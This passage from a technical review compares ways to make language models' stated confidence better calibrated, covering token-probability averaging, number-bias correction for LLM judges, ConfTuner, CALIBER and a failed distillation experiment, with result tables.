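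Their calculation treats the tens and units digits separately because a service normally returns probabilities only for the text the model wrote. In the example above, the tens digit averages 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 86. After a 9, the units digit is 5 two-thirds of the time and 0 otherwise, which adds 3.3. The total is 89.3, close to the exact 89. But the formula doesn't work for 100, because it would count the first digit as 10. If a model often answers 100, the developer should instead average the complete numbers, weighted by their probabilities.

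### Subtracting a preference for certain numbers

Token probabilities also make it possible to estimate which numbers a model prefers and correct for that. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, did this for five open models that score texts, so their results don't concern stated confidence. They asked each model for a random whole number within the scoring range, using ten wordings, and averaged the probability of each number. A model without preferences would give every number the same probability. They then adjusted the raw scores that the model converts into token probabilities:

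new score = old score + strength × log(equal share ÷ probability when asked for a random number)

In the earlier example, the question favoured 60 over 95, but the model's habit favoured 95 by a factor of six and outweighed it. A correction with a strength of 1 would remove that factor and leave 60 twice as likely as 95.

The better version put the scoring instructions before the request for a random number. The table shows the average rank correlation between model and human scores. It also covers the older method, which estimates the preference from an input with no content.

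| Task | No correction | Random-number correction | Correction from empty input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.130 | 0.138 | 0.156 |
| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.380 | 0.368 |
| Similarity of sentences | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.681 |
| Relatedness of sentences | 0.563 | 0.617 | 0.628 |

Most of the gain on sentence similarity came from Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The other four models improved only from 0.75 to 0.78 on average. On helpfulness, most models gave too many 3s on a scale from 0 to 4, but they showed little bias toward 3 when asked for a random number, so the correction made 3 even more likely. The same could happen with confidence if a model is biased toward 95 only when rating its own answers. A developer would also need questions with known answers to set the strength of the correction.

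### Training the model to report confidence

Training can change which questions get high confidence, which order-preserving recalibration cannot do. In *ConfTuner*, Li and colleagues read the model's probability for every number from 0 to 100 and trained it to reduce its expected Brier score:

loss = Σ probability of a number × (outcome − number ÷ 100)²

The loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. Taking the expected value would therefore add nothing for a fully trained model. Average ECE over five question sets fell from 0.277 to 0.108 in Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.378 to 0.287 in Qwen2.5-7B.

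In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state their confidence before and after reasoning. They rewarded the first number for matching the share of the model's sampled attempts that were correct, and the second for matching whether the particular answer was correct. They trained on mathematics and tested the second number on other subjects too.

| Test questions | 7B model, ECE | 7B model, AUROC | 30B model, ECE | 30B model, AUROC |
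|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.208 to 0.028 | 0.644 to 0.806 | 0.137 to 0.022 | 0.609 to 0.797 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 0.419 to 0.093 | 0.584 to 0.585 | 0.248 to 0.025 | 0.626 to 0.731 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.276 to 0.082 | 0.763 to 0.809 | 0.298 to 0.111 | 0.597 to 0.857 |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 0.720 to 0.296 | 0.592 to 0.669 | 0.887 to 0.399 | 0.583 to 0.673 |

Calibration improved everywhere, but the smaller model became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones in advanced science. Both models remained far too confident about obscure facts, where only about 5% of their answers were right. The mathematics results may be slightly too favorable, because Finlay and colleagues used the same test questions to choose which version of each model to report.

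Matching the reward to the moment seems to matter most on unfamiliar subjects. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two rewards, ECE worsened for both models on all three non-mathematics sets. On mathematics, it worsened for the 30B model but improved very slightly for the 7B model.

### A failed experiment and its repair

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state, in a single reply, a confidence based on how often it answered correctly across ten samples. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of right answers to each question set the confidence it should learn, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. The pre-registered plan kept only questions where the most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on false answers.

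The training lowered the model's AUROC from 0.554 to 0.509 on 1,000 new questions and reduced its accuracy by 7.6 percentage points. The filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples, so the model could do well in training by always stating 95% confidence.

Training on all 2,000 questions, a change made after seeing this result, raised AUROC to 0.774. A control model trained on the same confidence values in random order stayed at 0.501. But the model trained on all 2,000 questions gave almost no confidence values except 5% and 95%, and accuracy still fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. Of the answers marked 95%, 77.1% were right, as were 22.3% of those marked 5%. Recalibration could correct those two values but could not add values between them.

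The paper calls its target self-consistency, but the target counts right answers, which requires an answer key. A user therefore could not obtain the AUROC of 0.999 reported for the ten samples by measuring only how often the samples agree. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) also uses questions with known answers, but it uses them to recalibrate answer frequencies, which then become the training targets.

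### Does the training survive a new format?

A model trained to write good percentages may have learned to judge its answers, or only to write percentages. *ConfTuner* tested this most directly, by training models on percentages and then asking them for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence. Their AUROC was slightly lower than with percentages, but still higher than that of untrained models and models trained by other methods, so some of what they learned carried over to the new format. The test measured only AUROC, so it can't show whether calibration also carried over.

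*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) found that training models to rate their confidence on single questions didn't help them choose which of two questions they were more likely to get right, and training on the comparison didn't improve the single ratings. Training on both tasks together worked better, which suggests that developers should include several formats in the training data.

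Wang and colleagues improved ECE and AUROC in four formats, including a set of three labels and a scale from 0 to 9, by first training on examples spread evenly across confidence levels. However, they trained a separate model for each format. *CALIBER* changed the subject of the questions but kept the format. No one seems to have tested a trained model on a reversed scale or one with irregular ends, such as 3 to 38.

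### Choosing a remedy or another signal

The table shows one result for each remedy. The models and questions differ, so the gains aren't comparable between rows.

| Remedy | Cost | Example of change in AUROC | Main remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging four repeats | Four replies per question | 0.661 to 0.678 | Bias shared by all replies |
| Five levels of caution | Five replies per question | 0.565 to 0.745 | Possible underconfidence |
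| Platt scaling | About 200 questions with known answers | None | Wrong order of questions |
| Expected value | Token probabilities | 0.661 to 0.670 | Overconfidence |
| *CALIBER*, 7B model on trivia | Training | 0.763 to 0.809 | Unfamiliar subjects and formats |

If AUROC is well above 0.5 and the confidence numbers are only too high or too low overall, recalibration is usually enough. It needs checking whenever the prompt or model changes. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that a provider's update can alter both answers and calibration.

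If AUROC stays near 0.5 in every format, a different signal is likely to work better than a repaired confidence number. Before any training, Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. On the same questions, a measure of how evenly the model spread its probability over possible first tokens reached 0.701, and a probe of its internal states reached 0.805. The probe beat the 0.774 that the repaired training achieved, and the first-token measure came within about 0.07 of it. Neither signal made the answers less accurate.

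No alternative to stated confidence is best for every task. Token probability often does better than stated confidence on multiple-choice questions, but both token probability and sampling agreement did worse in Merdjanovska and colleagues' classification tasks. Developers can compare the available signals on their own task with a few hundred questions that have known answers.
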